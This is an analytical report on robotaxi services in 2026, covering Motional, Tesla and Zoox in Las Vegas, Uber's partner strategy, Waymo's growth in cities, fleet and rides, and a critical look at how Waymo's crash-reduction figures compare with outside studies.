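Motional's chief executive, Major (2026), wrote in *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas* that the cars had a new "AI-first" driving system, which the company developed so it could expand more cheaply. Hyundai Motor Group's *How Motional’s Robotaxi is Making Driverless Vehicles a Safe, Reliable and Accessible* (2026) describes this as a move to end-to-end driving. In such a system, a trained model turns sensor data more or less directly into driving decisions, whereas older designs use separate programs to recognize objects, predict their movements and plan a path.

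Motional's driverless service began on Wednesday, December 2. The cars run from noon to 10 p.m. daily, according to Dnistran in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*, which leaves out the hours when people go home from shows and bars. Pickup points include the casinos' rideshare zones on the Strip, downtown venues and shopping districts. In March, the stops included the Westgate resort and Town Square, a shopping area near the airport, but not the airport itself.

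TechSpot called this Motional's first commercial service, but The Next Web had already called the March service commercial. They seem to disagree about whether a service with supervised cars counts as commercial. The same distinction explains how Reuters could call Zoox the only robotaxi company selling rides in September, even though Uber's customers had been riding in Motional's cars for six months.

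A Motional spokesperson told Dnistran that the company aimed to have hundreds of robotaxis in Las Vegas and Pittsburgh by the end of 2026. That figure includes cars for testing and development, so Motional could reach it with very few cars available to Uber's customers.

Major wrote in March that Motional had given more than 130,000 rides to the public, but an undated page from the company uses the same figure for "customer rides and deliveries across 3 different cities". The Las Vegas passenger total is therefore probably smaller, and almost all of those trips had an employee on board. They are good evidence that Motional can run a ride service, but much weaker evidence that its cars can operate without an employee, especially because the company has since replaced the driving system.

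Nam (2026), in *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*, reported that the supervised cars had logged more than 1 million miles since 2022, but not how often the operators had to take over. Without that number, the mileage is hard to interpret, because it could include ten interventions or 10,000. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Motional to roll dice in Las Vegas for Ioniq 5 robotaxi launch* describes a ride during which a taxi tried to cut in and the Motional car stopped and changed lanes without the safety driver touching the wheel. One ride is too few to estimate how often operators intervene.

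Nam also listed the Ioniq 5's high ratings from NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which apply to the version sold to consumers. The ratings are relevant to how well passengers would fare in a crash, but they do not assess Motional's software.

The day after the launch, Hyundai's chairman, Chung Euisun, told reporters "it is true that we are lagging behind" Tesla and Chinese vehicles, and said Hyundai would catch up in about two years.

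### Tesla

Tesla has had permission to carry passengers in Las Vegas since July 27, when the Nevada Transportation Authority issued an interim order for 10 cars. Popa reported that the order confined the cars to the Strip corridor and barred pickups within a quarter mile of Harry Reid International Airport. Each car had to display the word "Robotaxi", and Tesla had to tell riders before every trip that the car was driverless.

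The order also required Tesla to report any crash, security incident or system failure within five working days, as well as any robotaxi that became disabled on a Nevada road. These reports are much more informative than the crash summaries that Nevada normally requires after six and 12 months. It is unclear whether the requirement still applied after the full approval on August 20.

Tesla may well be testing in Las Vegas, but there is no sign that it has used either approval to open to the public. On December 3, TechSpot reported that Tesla's website listed the city only as one of its next destinations, along with Phoenix and Jacksonville. Dnistran named only Waymo and Zoox as Motional's rivals in the city, and Focal News' *Motional, Uber launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026) did the same on December 5.

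Tesla would now need to add nearly 70 cars a week to have 2,500 in Las Vegas by next August, the number its engineer said would please the company. Waymo, Tesla and Avride, another self-driving company, together have more than 1,000 robotaxis on the road in all of Texas, where most companies have started, according to Dnistran. Tesla builds its own cars, so supply may not be the main obstacle, but the company looks very unlikely to reach 2,500 in Las Vegas by next summer.

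If Tesla's approval has the same terms as the draft order for Uber's subsidiary, Tesla has until December 18 to meet the conditions for a permit.

It isn't certain which car Tesla would use. In eight cities in Texas and Florida, it gives driverless rides in the Model Y, an ordinary SUV. It also builds the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel. Dozens of Cybercabs began running in Austin on September 3, according to Condon's *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears*. TechSpot wrote three months later that the Cybercab was not yet available to the general public. It may have meant that people can't buy one, since Condon describes a taxi service. A two-seater would be a poor fit for the groups of friends and families who visit Las Vegas.

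### Uber's app and permit

Uber gave up developing its own self-driving cars and now wants other companies' cars on its app. Singh (2026) writes in *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber* that Uber aims to control booking, dispatch and payment while the developers compete on the cars. Uber has more than 30 partners in self-driving vehicles, including delivery robots and drones, and many have not started commercial service.

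Uber's subsidiary Aviari also has regulatory approval for up to 1,000 robotaxis in Las Vegas, which Zoox and Motional are to supply, according to Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026). This might let Zoox grow past the 100 cars on its own permit. But a Zoox car can take bookings from both its own app and Uber's, and it is unclear how the state would count it.

Zoox's cars joined Uber's app on November 16. The companies had promised a summer launch when they announced the partnership in March. The delay is understandable, because Zoox got its federal exemption at the end of July and Aviari got its state approval three weeks later. Zoox (2026) said in March that it would also keep its own app, and it has.

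Uber might assign a robotaxi to anyone who requests an UberX, Comfort, Electric or Comfort Electric ride, but customers can't order one directly. Choosing autonomous cars in the app's settings improves the odds. Customers who choose Wait & Save, Uber's cheaper and slower option, might also get a Zoox. Those who want a human driver can decline the match. Uber hasn't published the odds, but with so few cars, most requests must still go to human drivers.

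Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said on the third-quarter earnings call that a dedicated robotaxi option would come "as availability and reliability improve". Technopolis News also reports that he described Las Vegas as the first US city with two fully driverless partners on the app. That became true for riders only on December 2, when Motional removed its operators.

Uber and Zoox have also become the rideshare and robotaxi partners of MGM Resorts, which operates New York-New York, Luxor and several other large hotels on the Strip. The three companies plan to work on pickup points and signs. Pickups at the big resorts are awkward, so this could matter more than fleet size. Waymo has a similar advantage at Allegiant Stadium, and perhaps at The Venetian. It is unclear whether the MGM agreement restricts Waymo's access to MGM's hotels.

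### What differs for riders and for costs

Zoox is probably the easiest choice for a visitor who wants a driverless ride today. Its app offers only robotaxis, and Waymo was still admitting people by invitation at the end of October. Waymo is better for trips that don't start or end at a resort, because its riders can go to any address in the service area. Motional mainly suits people who already use Uber and don't mind which kind of car arrives.

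Zoox's fares are similar to those of the comfort tier on other ride-hailing services, with extra fees for the airport and busy places such as the Sphere. Uber adds no surcharge for a Zoox, according to Kommersant's *Uber запустил поездки на роботакси Amazon без руля и педалей* (2026), a Russian report. Someone who orders an UberX and gets a Zoox could therefore pay less than someone who books the same car through Zoox's app.

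Waymo, Zoox and Motional all combine cameras with lidar and radar. Tesla relies on cameras, which makes its cars cheaper to build but leaves them without a separate measurement of distance when glare or darkness affects the picture. Both conditions are common in Las Vegas, but Tesla has not yet opened there, so there is no local record to compare.

The companies also differ in which costs they carry themselves. Zoox designs its own vehicle, while Waymo and Uber depend more on partners for vehicles and fleet service, according to Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026). Zoox can design the cabin to suit its business, but it has to spread the cost of an entire car program over a small fleet. Waymo and Motional start with vehicles from established manufacturers. Zoox also has to pay for maintenance in Las Vegas because Uber won't service its cars there, although Uber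 cleans and services Waymo's in Austin and Atlanta.

Operating hours matter because a robotaxi costs about the same whether it is working or parked. Zoox operates 21 hours a day and Motional 10. If their cars cost the same per day, Motional would have to earn more than twice as much per hour of service to cover that cost. The real gap is smaller because a Zoox runs for about 16 hours on a charge and can't work all 21 hours without recharging.

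A company that offers rides through Uber's app spends less on finding customers, but Uber presumably takes a share of the fare. Uber and Zoox didn't disclose how they would divide the revenue when they announced their agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Strikes Deal With Amazon’s Zoox to Offer Robotaxi Rides* (2026). Without knowing Uber's share or the cost of the cars, outsiders can't work out whether Zoox earns more from a ride booked on its own app than from one booked on Uber's. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, expects robotaxis to become more profitable for Uber than human drivers, but his forecast doesn't cover its partners' profits.

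Macdonald also said that human drivers will remain important because they can work when robotaxis can't. In Las Vegas, they give Uber an advantage over Waymo because they can serve parts of the valley that Waymo doesn't.

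## Waymo's US network after September

Las Vegas brought the number of US cities where Waymo carries the public to 15, up from 11 at the end of August 2026. That is a large increase in cities, but the four new ones added only about 13% to the area Waymo serves and probably had no more than 5% of its cars.

### How many cities

By Waymo's count, it served six metropolitan areas at the beginning of February. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) put the total at 10 later that month, when the company opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on the same day. Nashville brought the total to 11 in April, the September 1 launches brought it to 14, and Las Vegas brought it to 15. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, also gave 15 on October 30.

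| City | First public riders | How to book at the end of October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles, Miami, Phoenix, San Francisco | before February 2026 | Waymo's app |
| Atlanta, Austin | before February 2026 | Uber's app only |
| Orlando | February 2026 | Waymo's app |
| Dallas | February 2026 | Waymo's app, open to everyone since August 4 |
| Houston | February 2026 | Waymo's app, open to everyone since August 20 |
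| San Antonio | February 2026 | Waymo's app, open to everyone since October 14 |
| Nashville | April 2026 | Waymo's app, open to everyone since June 25, or Lyft's |
| San Diego, Tampa | September 1, 2026 | Waymo's app, open to everyone since October 14 |
| Denver | September 1, 2026 | Waymo's app, by invitation |
| Las Vegas | September 14, 2026 | Waymo's app, by invitation |

Herger (2026), in *Waymo is now live in Tampa, San Diego, and Denver*, counted 15 Waymo fleets on September 1, one more than the company did. Las Vegas should then have brought the total to 16, but Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, gave 15 metropolitan areas on October 20. Herger may have already included Las Vegas in the September count, which would explain both figures. Waymo had announced driverless employee rides there in July, and some outlets reported this as a launch. Herger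 may instead have first counted two parts of one region separately, such as San Francisco and Silicon Valley, and later merged them. Neither post names a city missing from Waymo's list, so the difference is probably in how the areas were counted.

"City" is used loosely here, and a count of municipalities would be much higher than 15. Waymo's Los Angeles service, for example, also covers Torrance, Manhattan Beach and Redondo Beach, and its San Francisco service extends to San José.

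Denver and Las Vegas still required an invitation at the end of October, so at most 13 cities had a Waymo service open to anyone. In Austin and Atlanta, riders can book a Waymo only through Uber, though Waymo plans to offer direct booking there from January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026). Excluding those two as well leaves at most 11 cities where anyone could book through Waymo's own app.

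On July 8, Waymo described a network of "over 10 cities where anyone can simply download an app" and order a car. It served 11 cities at the time, but Dallas, Houston and San Antonio still had waiting lists, so at most eight were open to anyone.

### Service area

Waymo's latest total for its service area appears to date from May, when the company said it would cover more than 1,400 square miles in 11 cities within a few weeks. Denver opened with 60 square miles, San Diego and Tampa with about 50 each, and Las Vegas with 24. These additions, about 184 square miles, would bring the total to nearly 1,600, with about 12% of it in the four new cities. That share would be smaller if Waymo expanded any of its older service areas between June and September.

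Waymo's service areas in the cities where it already operated averaged about 127 square miles, compared with 46 in the new ones. The Phoenix service area, at 350 square miles, is nearly twice as large as the four September areas combined.

On October 27, Waymo announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five cities over the following week, more than it had gained from opening four new cities in September. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, notes that the addition is about the size of Tesla's entire Houston service area.

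In Los Angeles, Waymo extended its service down the coast to Torrance. In Nashville it expanded farther south to the zoo, and in Orlando it nearly doubled its coverage on the east side and improved service downtown. The Bay Area extension includes the Berryessa train station, which gives riders a new connection to BART. San Diego was the only one of the five areas where Waymo had launched in September. Its new territory includes University City, Clairemont and La Jolla, according to Lambert.

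The additions average 50 square miles per city, about the size of a typical new Waymo launch. Extending an existing service is probably easier than launching in a new city, because Waymo already has a depot and customers with the app, and has already trained local police and firefighters. The network would cover at least 1,800 square miles if Waymo completed these additions and did not withdraw from anywhere else.

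State data from California could give a very misleading impression of this growth. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo's latest quarterly filing lists 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 tracts in five. The longer list matches the area that regulators approved in August, which includes Sacramento, where Waymo had no public service, so the increase didn't mean that riders could go to three times as many places. The number of trips in each tract is hidden, so outsiders can't use the filing to see where people ride.

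### Cars

Published figures for Waymo's fleet range from 3,500 to 4,500 and don't rise steadily. Alvarez, citing US safety filings, gave about 4,000 robotaxis in May, but Chuang reported 3,500 in August. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) gave 4,000 again on October 19, and Herger gave 4,000 to 4,500 the next day.

Waymo probably didn't lose 500 cars over the summer. The safety filings may include test cars, while the August figure may cover only cars that carry riders. The figures are precise enough to estimate the size of the fleet, but not how much it grew between May and October.

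Waymo had only about 300 Ojais in its commercial fleet in August, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). That was less than a tenth of its cars, so the network as a whole still depended on the older Jaguars, even though Ojais made up most of the fleet in Denver, San Diego and Las Vegas.

Waymo hasn't published exact fleet sizes for the four September cities. If each had 25 to 50 cars, in line with the "dozens" in Denver and Las Vegas, they had 100 to 200 altogether.

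| Measure, mid-September | Four new cities | Whole US network | New cities' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | 4 | 15 | 27% |
| Service area | about 184 square miles | nearly 1,600 square miles | about 12% |
| Cars | perhaps 100 to 200 | about 4,000 | about 2.5% to 5% |

The estimate for cars is the weakest of the three because San Diego and Tampa could have had larger fleets. But even 100 cars in each of the four cities would be only 10% of the total. The September launches took Waymo into four more cities but added relatively little to the overall size of its network.

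### Trips

Waymo gave more than 400,000 rides a week in February and about half a million in August. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had a goal of 1 million a week in 2026, according to the title of Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026).

California publishes better data than Waymo does. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard, who used Robotaxi Tracker's compilation of state filings. This was a record and 50% more than in September 2025. But growth since the spring was much slower. September's weekly average was only 8% above April's weekly peak, and the July and August average had fallen to about 288,000 a week. Waymo's pause in freeway driving, which lasted more than two months until the end of July, may explain much of the dip.

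If California had about 288,000 of Waymo's half million weekly rides in August, the other states had roughly 212,000. Adding September's California figure to that gives a national total of about 570,000, assuming ridership elsewhere stayed the same. Waymo would need about 75% more weekly rides to reach its goal of a million by the end of December. It took six months to grow by 25% earlier in the year, so it will very probably fall short.

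The number of cities Waymo serves is a poor guide to its ridership. California has three of the 15 cities but, by the same calculation, probably more than half of the rides. San Diego had only just opened, so it can't have contributed many of them.

At about 140 rides per car per week, Waymo would need around 7,100 cars to provide a million rides a week. Adding cars would increase rides, but perhaps by less than Waymo needs. In California, its cars drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and the share of miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%.

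Hubbard suggests three possible reasons for the empty driving: Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, it may have sent cars to prepare new territory, or the gradual return to freeways may have left cars in the wrong places. Only the first would be a serious problem for the million-ride goal. Rides rebounded in September to about 24% above the July and August average, which is some evidence against that explanation. Quarterly figures aren't enough to show which explanation is right, but if the empty share stays near 48% through the end of the year, the temporary explanations will look less plausible.

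The usual figure for total rides is out of date. In February, Waymo said it had passed 20 million rides, including 15 million in 2025, and Popa still gave "more than 20 million" in mid-September. At 400,000 to 500,000 rides a week, Waymo would have added 13 to 16 million by then, so the total was probably 33 to 36 million.

### The cities still waiting

Waymo's map of US cities had 30 places in August. Waymo now serves 15 of them, and the other 15 are Baltimore, Boston, Charlotte, Chicago, Detroit, Minneapolis, New Orleans, New York, Philadelphia, Pittsburgh, Portland, Sacramento, Seattle, St. Louis and Washington. Service does not appear to have opened to the public in any of these other cities by early December.

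In February, Waymo said it was laying the groundwork for more than 20 additional cities in 2026, including some abroad. Hong describes this as a plan to expand into those cities during the year, which is a stronger commitment. Waymo opened nine new US cities between February and September, less than half of 20. But preparing a city can mean little more than mapping it, so that count doesn't show that Waymo broke its promise.

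Sacramento may be among the cities closest to opening. The August approval for San Diego also covered Sacramento, so the launch date probably depends more on Waymo's testing and supply of cars than on state permission.

Detroit has waited longer. Of the three cities whose announcement Wessling reported in November 2025, it is the only one still without public service.

Snow is a likely reason for Waymo's caution. Ten of the 15 waiting cities get snow regularly, including Detroit, Minneapolis, Chicago and Boston, while most of the cities Waymo already serves rarely or never do. Denver's first winter is therefore important despite the small fleet there. If the Ojais have to stop every time it snows in Denver, Waymo will struggle to offer a dependable service in much of the Midwest and Northeast. Law is also an obstacle in some places, and Portland and Washington are still arguing over their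 own rules.

Waymo also missed its September date for commercial service in London, where Popa reported that no operator yet had permission to sell driverless rides.

### What limits growth

Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026), a Reuters summary of DiMauro's reporting. The targets come from people familiar with the plans, and Waymo did not immediately respond to Reuters. To grow from about 4,000 cars on October 19 to 8,000 by the end of the year, Waymo would have to add around 385 a week. It added roughly 55 to 110 a week between August and October, if the published fleet figures are comparable.

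Jaguar stopped making the I-Pace in December 2024, Herger writes, so Waymo can only use those it already has. Waymo (2025) said it planned to turn thousands of them into robotaxis at a 239,000-square-foot plant in Mesa, near Phoenix, which it runs with the car-parts company Magna. The same plant now finishes the Zeekr vans, including the silver Ojai. Waymo was increasing production of the Ojai in October.

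Waymo had imported more than 3,200 of these vans by early August, more than 2,600 of them in 2026, according to Carscoops' *Google’s Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Only about 300, or roughly one in ten, were in commercial service that month. Some of the rest were presumably test cars, and others were waiting for equipment or for a city to open. Waymo had far more vans than it could put into service, which suggests that shipping was not the main bottleneck that summer.

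Herger reports that Waymo expects to have imported 5,100 vans by the end of the year. With the roughly 3,000 cars it had in February, most of them Jaguars, that would make about 8,000. To meet its 2026 target, Waymo therefore seems to need almost every van in the fleet by December 31, unless it is counting vehicles it owns but hasn't yet put into service.

Waymo would need 12,000 more vehicles to grow from 8,000 to the 2027 target of 20,000. At its 2026 pace of importing about 370 vans a month, or roughly 4,500 a year, it would end 2027 with about 12,500.

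The 127.5% US tariff on Chinese electric cars makes it harder for Waymo to speed up imports of the Ojai. By the estimates that Carscoops cites, a van with a declared value of about $38,000 costs Waymo around $86,500 after the tariff, and the self-driving equipment adds another $25,000. The total, about $111,500, is far below the estimated $200,000 for a Jaguar robotaxi, so Waymo still has a reason to switch to the Ojai.

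A ban could be more serious than a tariff. According to Herger, the US prohibits imports of Chinese and Russian cars that contain connected or autonomous software. Waymo installs its own driving system in Arizona, which is probably why the vans can enter the country. The company is therefore exposed to any stricter rule, such as one that covered the vehicle regardless of its software. This risk may be partly why Waymo imported so many vans before it could use them, but that is a guess.

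The Hyundai Ioniq 5 is the obvious alternative because the restrictions on Chinese cars don't apply to it. Waymo began testing its version in July with the driving system in control and a specialist aboard, and Herger wrote in October that observers had spotted very few of them. The car still has to complete driverless testing and employee rides before it can carry the public. Unless Waymo moves quickly, the Ioniq 5 won't add many cars to the fleet before the second half of 2027.

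Money is a less immediate limit. In October, Waymo closed a $5 billion loan, its first debt financing, from lenders including PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street. The loan alone would cover the cost of adding 16,000 vehicles at $111,500 each, about $1.8 billion. But Waymo also has to pay for its operations. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, Hong reports. Those figures include other businesses, so they don't show Waymo's own loss.

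Waymo also needs depots where crews can charge, clean and repair the cars. These need a large electricity supply and should be close to the service area, because driving to and from them adds miles without passengers. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, or about 360,000 a day. At two to three miles per kilowatt-hour, they would use as much electricity as roughly 4,000 to 6,000 American homes. Five times as many cars would need several times as much charging capacity, and a utility can take much longer to connect a new depot than Waymo takes to fit sensors to a van.

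Waymo would also need more remote staff, as Stumpf (2026) points out in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Waymo wouldn't tell Senator Markey's office how often its cars need help, but the California filings partly show it. Hubbard found that the company reported 161,824 stops with remote assistance in the third quarter, about four for every 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so empty cars need help as well. In February, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 cars. At that ratio, a fleet of 20,000 would need around 470 on duty, unless the software comes to need less help.

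## Crash statistics and what they say about the new cities

When Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, it said its cars have 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers do. The figure came from an analysis Waymo (2026) published on June 24, covering 220 million driverless miles through March in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. It includes no miles from the four new cities. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the five areas studied, but the size of the reduction depends a lot on the human benchmark, which is the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads.

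### Which crashes count

Robotaxi companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo bases its study on the reports it files. Waymo counts only crashes in which its car had no human driver, whether or not passengers were aboard. It includes only surface streets because it has too few freeway miles to compare. It counts crashes regardless of fault, so if a speeding driver hits a Waymo at a red light and someone in a third car gets hurt, that is an injury crash for Waymo.

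For serious crashes, Waymo requests the police report and checks whether an officer recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. If the report doesn't arrive before publication, Waymo lists the crash as "unknown", so the latest serious crashes may be missing from the total.

Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked. Police data also omit such vehicles, so this makes the comparison fairer. But if a Waymo stopped suddenly and two other cars collided while avoiding it, the crash wouldn't count against Waymo, just as it wouldn't count against a human driver who did the same.

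### Where the human benchmark comes from

Waymo calculates the crash rate for human drivers from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because when two human drivers collide, the miles driven by both cars are in the total. Nationally, the 2022 figures work out to 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

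Human crash rates also vary within a county, and are generally higher in dense areas. Since October 2024, Waymo has weighted the human rate in each part of a city by how many miles its own cars drive there, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). It compares its cars with local averages, and can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual. The lack of adjustment may work against Waymo if its cars do an unusual amount of late-night driving, when human crash rates are higher. Quartz (2026) overstated how close the match is when it said the comparison was with people "traveling identical routes during the same timeframe".

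The other adjustment is for under-reporting. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, whereas Waymo must report all of its own. Waymo therefore divides the police-reported injury crash benchmark by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. It does not make this adjustment to the benchmarks for serious crashes or airbag deployments.

The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo says the true share may vary by city. Without the correction, the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles would fall to about 2.56. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would then be 74% lower instead of 82%, so the correction accounts for only a small part of the reduction.

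Waymo's results for the five areas, through June 2026, show how much the benchmark matters:

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
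| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's injury crash rate varies between cities by a factor of less than two, while the human benchmark varies by a factor of more than three. Atlanta has one of the largest reductions relative to the benchmark, even though Waymo's cars have more injury crashes per mile there than in Phoenix. A large percentage reduction in a new city could therefore reflect a high crash rate among human drivers there.

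### The September 24 update

Ten days after opening in Las Vegas, Waymo extended the analysis to the end of June, bringing the total to just over 270 million miles. It reported 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) and 95% fewer serious crashes than it would expect from human drivers. Waymo's safety page gives the number of crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The numbers in the first three rows below are calculated from the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided.

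| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | about 1,026 | about 185 | 82% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

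The largest percentage reduction is in single-vehicle injury crashes, at 97%. Waymo had two, and human drivers would have had about 72. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the roughly 404 expected, and that difference makes up almost half of the 841 crashes avoided. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, at 48%. Waymo had 88, almost half of all its injury crashes, against 169 expected.

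In its September post, Waymo reasoned that each of the 841 avoided crashes would have injured at least one person, so "at least 841 people" avoided injury. But 841 is an estimate and could be too high. Without the correction for under-reporting, the same calculation gives about 513.

Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% at 170 million miles to 94% in June and 95% in September, but this isn't good evidence that the cars are improving. The June figure represented 47 fewer serious crashes, which implies about 50 expected and 3 observed. The September figures also imply 3 observed, and the 92% figure is consistent with 3. The count seems to have stayed the same while the miles increased. One more serious crash would have put the September figure at 93%.

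Waymo shows 95% confidence intervals as error bars on its charts. Treating crashes as random, independent events gives approximate intervals from the counts. The reduction is roughly 79% to 84% for injury crashes, based on about 185 crashes, and 85% to 99% for serious crashes, based on three. Chance alone is therefore very unlikely to explain either reduction, although the estimate of a 95% reduction in serious crashes is imprecise. These intervals assume that the benchmark is right, and for injury crashes an error in the benchmark could easily matter more than chance.

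### Analyses from outside Waymo

The best outside check is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared robotaxi and human-driver crashes from 2021 to 2024 and handled under-reporting in nearly the opposite way to Waymo. They didn't adjust the police data on human drivers, and they removed minor robotaxi crashes that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported to the police.

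The researchers read the written accounts of hundreds of crashes and judged each one. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, which can make a trivial bump look costly, and kept the doubtful cases. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The study didn't weight the human rates by Waymo's mix of cities, but doing so changes the result only to 67%.

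For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. That result excludes seven Waymo crashes of unknown severity. If all seven had caused injuries, the reduction would still be about 72%.

Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance. They didn't find fewer crashes with cyclists, but Waymo's cars had only three, too few to contradict the 86% reduction Waymo later reported.

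The two studies agree less on how often people crash. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, far below Waymo's estimate of 3.77. Correcting for under-reporting would raise 1.49 to about 2.19. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from location, because IIHS used whole urban areas. Its San Francisco area includes surrounding places such as Oakland, and its human injury crash rate there was 1.27, compared with Waymo's estimate of 6.71.

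Even if 2.19 were the right benchmark, Waymo's latest injury rate of 0.67 would be 69% lower. This comparison is harsh on Waymo because it doesn't adjust for Waymo driving more in dense areas. It also mixes slightly different periods.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify federal crash reports, then compared the mix of crash types with that in a national sample of crashes by human drivers. This method doesn't need mileage, so it can include companies that don't publish it. The share of driverless crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share for human drivers. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46, although that result depends more on the model's classifications.

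Jang's results can't show whether robotaxis crash less often overall, because a company with a normal mix of crash types could still have a very high crash rate. But they are consistent with Waymo's data, in which intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell the most. Waymo accounted for about 79% of the driverless crashes in Jang's sample, so both sources mostly describe the same company's cars.

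Insurance claims don't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with those of human drivers in the same zip codes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on pricing insurance when driverless cars enter new areas, summarizes the results. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with newer cars that have driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

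Liability claims also reflect fault more closely than crash counts do, because someone has to seek payment from the party they hold responsible. This may be why the reduction in injury claims is larger than the reduction in injury crashes. An earlier peer-reviewed Swiss Re study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims.

Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that NAMIC, an insurance trade association, still wants credible data on how often claims occur, what causes them and how much they cost. Insurers need to know the size of losses as well as their number to set premiums, and one badly damaged robotaxi could cost far more to repair than an ordinary car.

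### Objections and Waymo's replies

Waymo's employees wrote the papers behind its method, and Waymo supplies both the crash reports and the mileage. Waymo says that the papers were peer reviewed, that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations, and that NHTSA can act if a company's reports are inconsistent.

The IIHS study is a stronger answer than any of these, but it isn't fully independent of Waymo. It also relied on Waymo's mileage, and Teoh and Kidd had written a checklist for this kind of research with several Waymo researchers. The wording of the crash reports is another weakness. The recorded damage indicated that the driverless car hit the other party in 26 crashes, but Jang's language model classified only seven of them that way, apparently because the companies' accounts influenced it.

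The average human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and exhausted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a Waymo drives as well as a careful person. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also lacks mileage data for taxi and ride-hailing drivers, who would be the most natural comparison for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an Uber. Teoh and colleagues consider comparisons with average drivers and with careful drivers both legitimate. The Swiss Re result for newer cars helps a little, since it rules out old vehicles as the main explanation for Waymo's better record.

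In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved empty cars, which have nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 14% of driverless crashes with an empty car caused an injury, compared with 44% of those with passengers and 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. By that estimate, empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often a crash causes injury. They don't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes.

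Waymo's best reply is that airbag crashes are also down 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. But empty driving also adds traffic. If 47.9% of Waymo's miles everywhere were driven without a rider, as in California in the third quarter, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a rider, still about 66% below the human benchmark. Human ride-hailing drivers also spend time without a passenger, so a comparison with them would be more favorable to Waymo.

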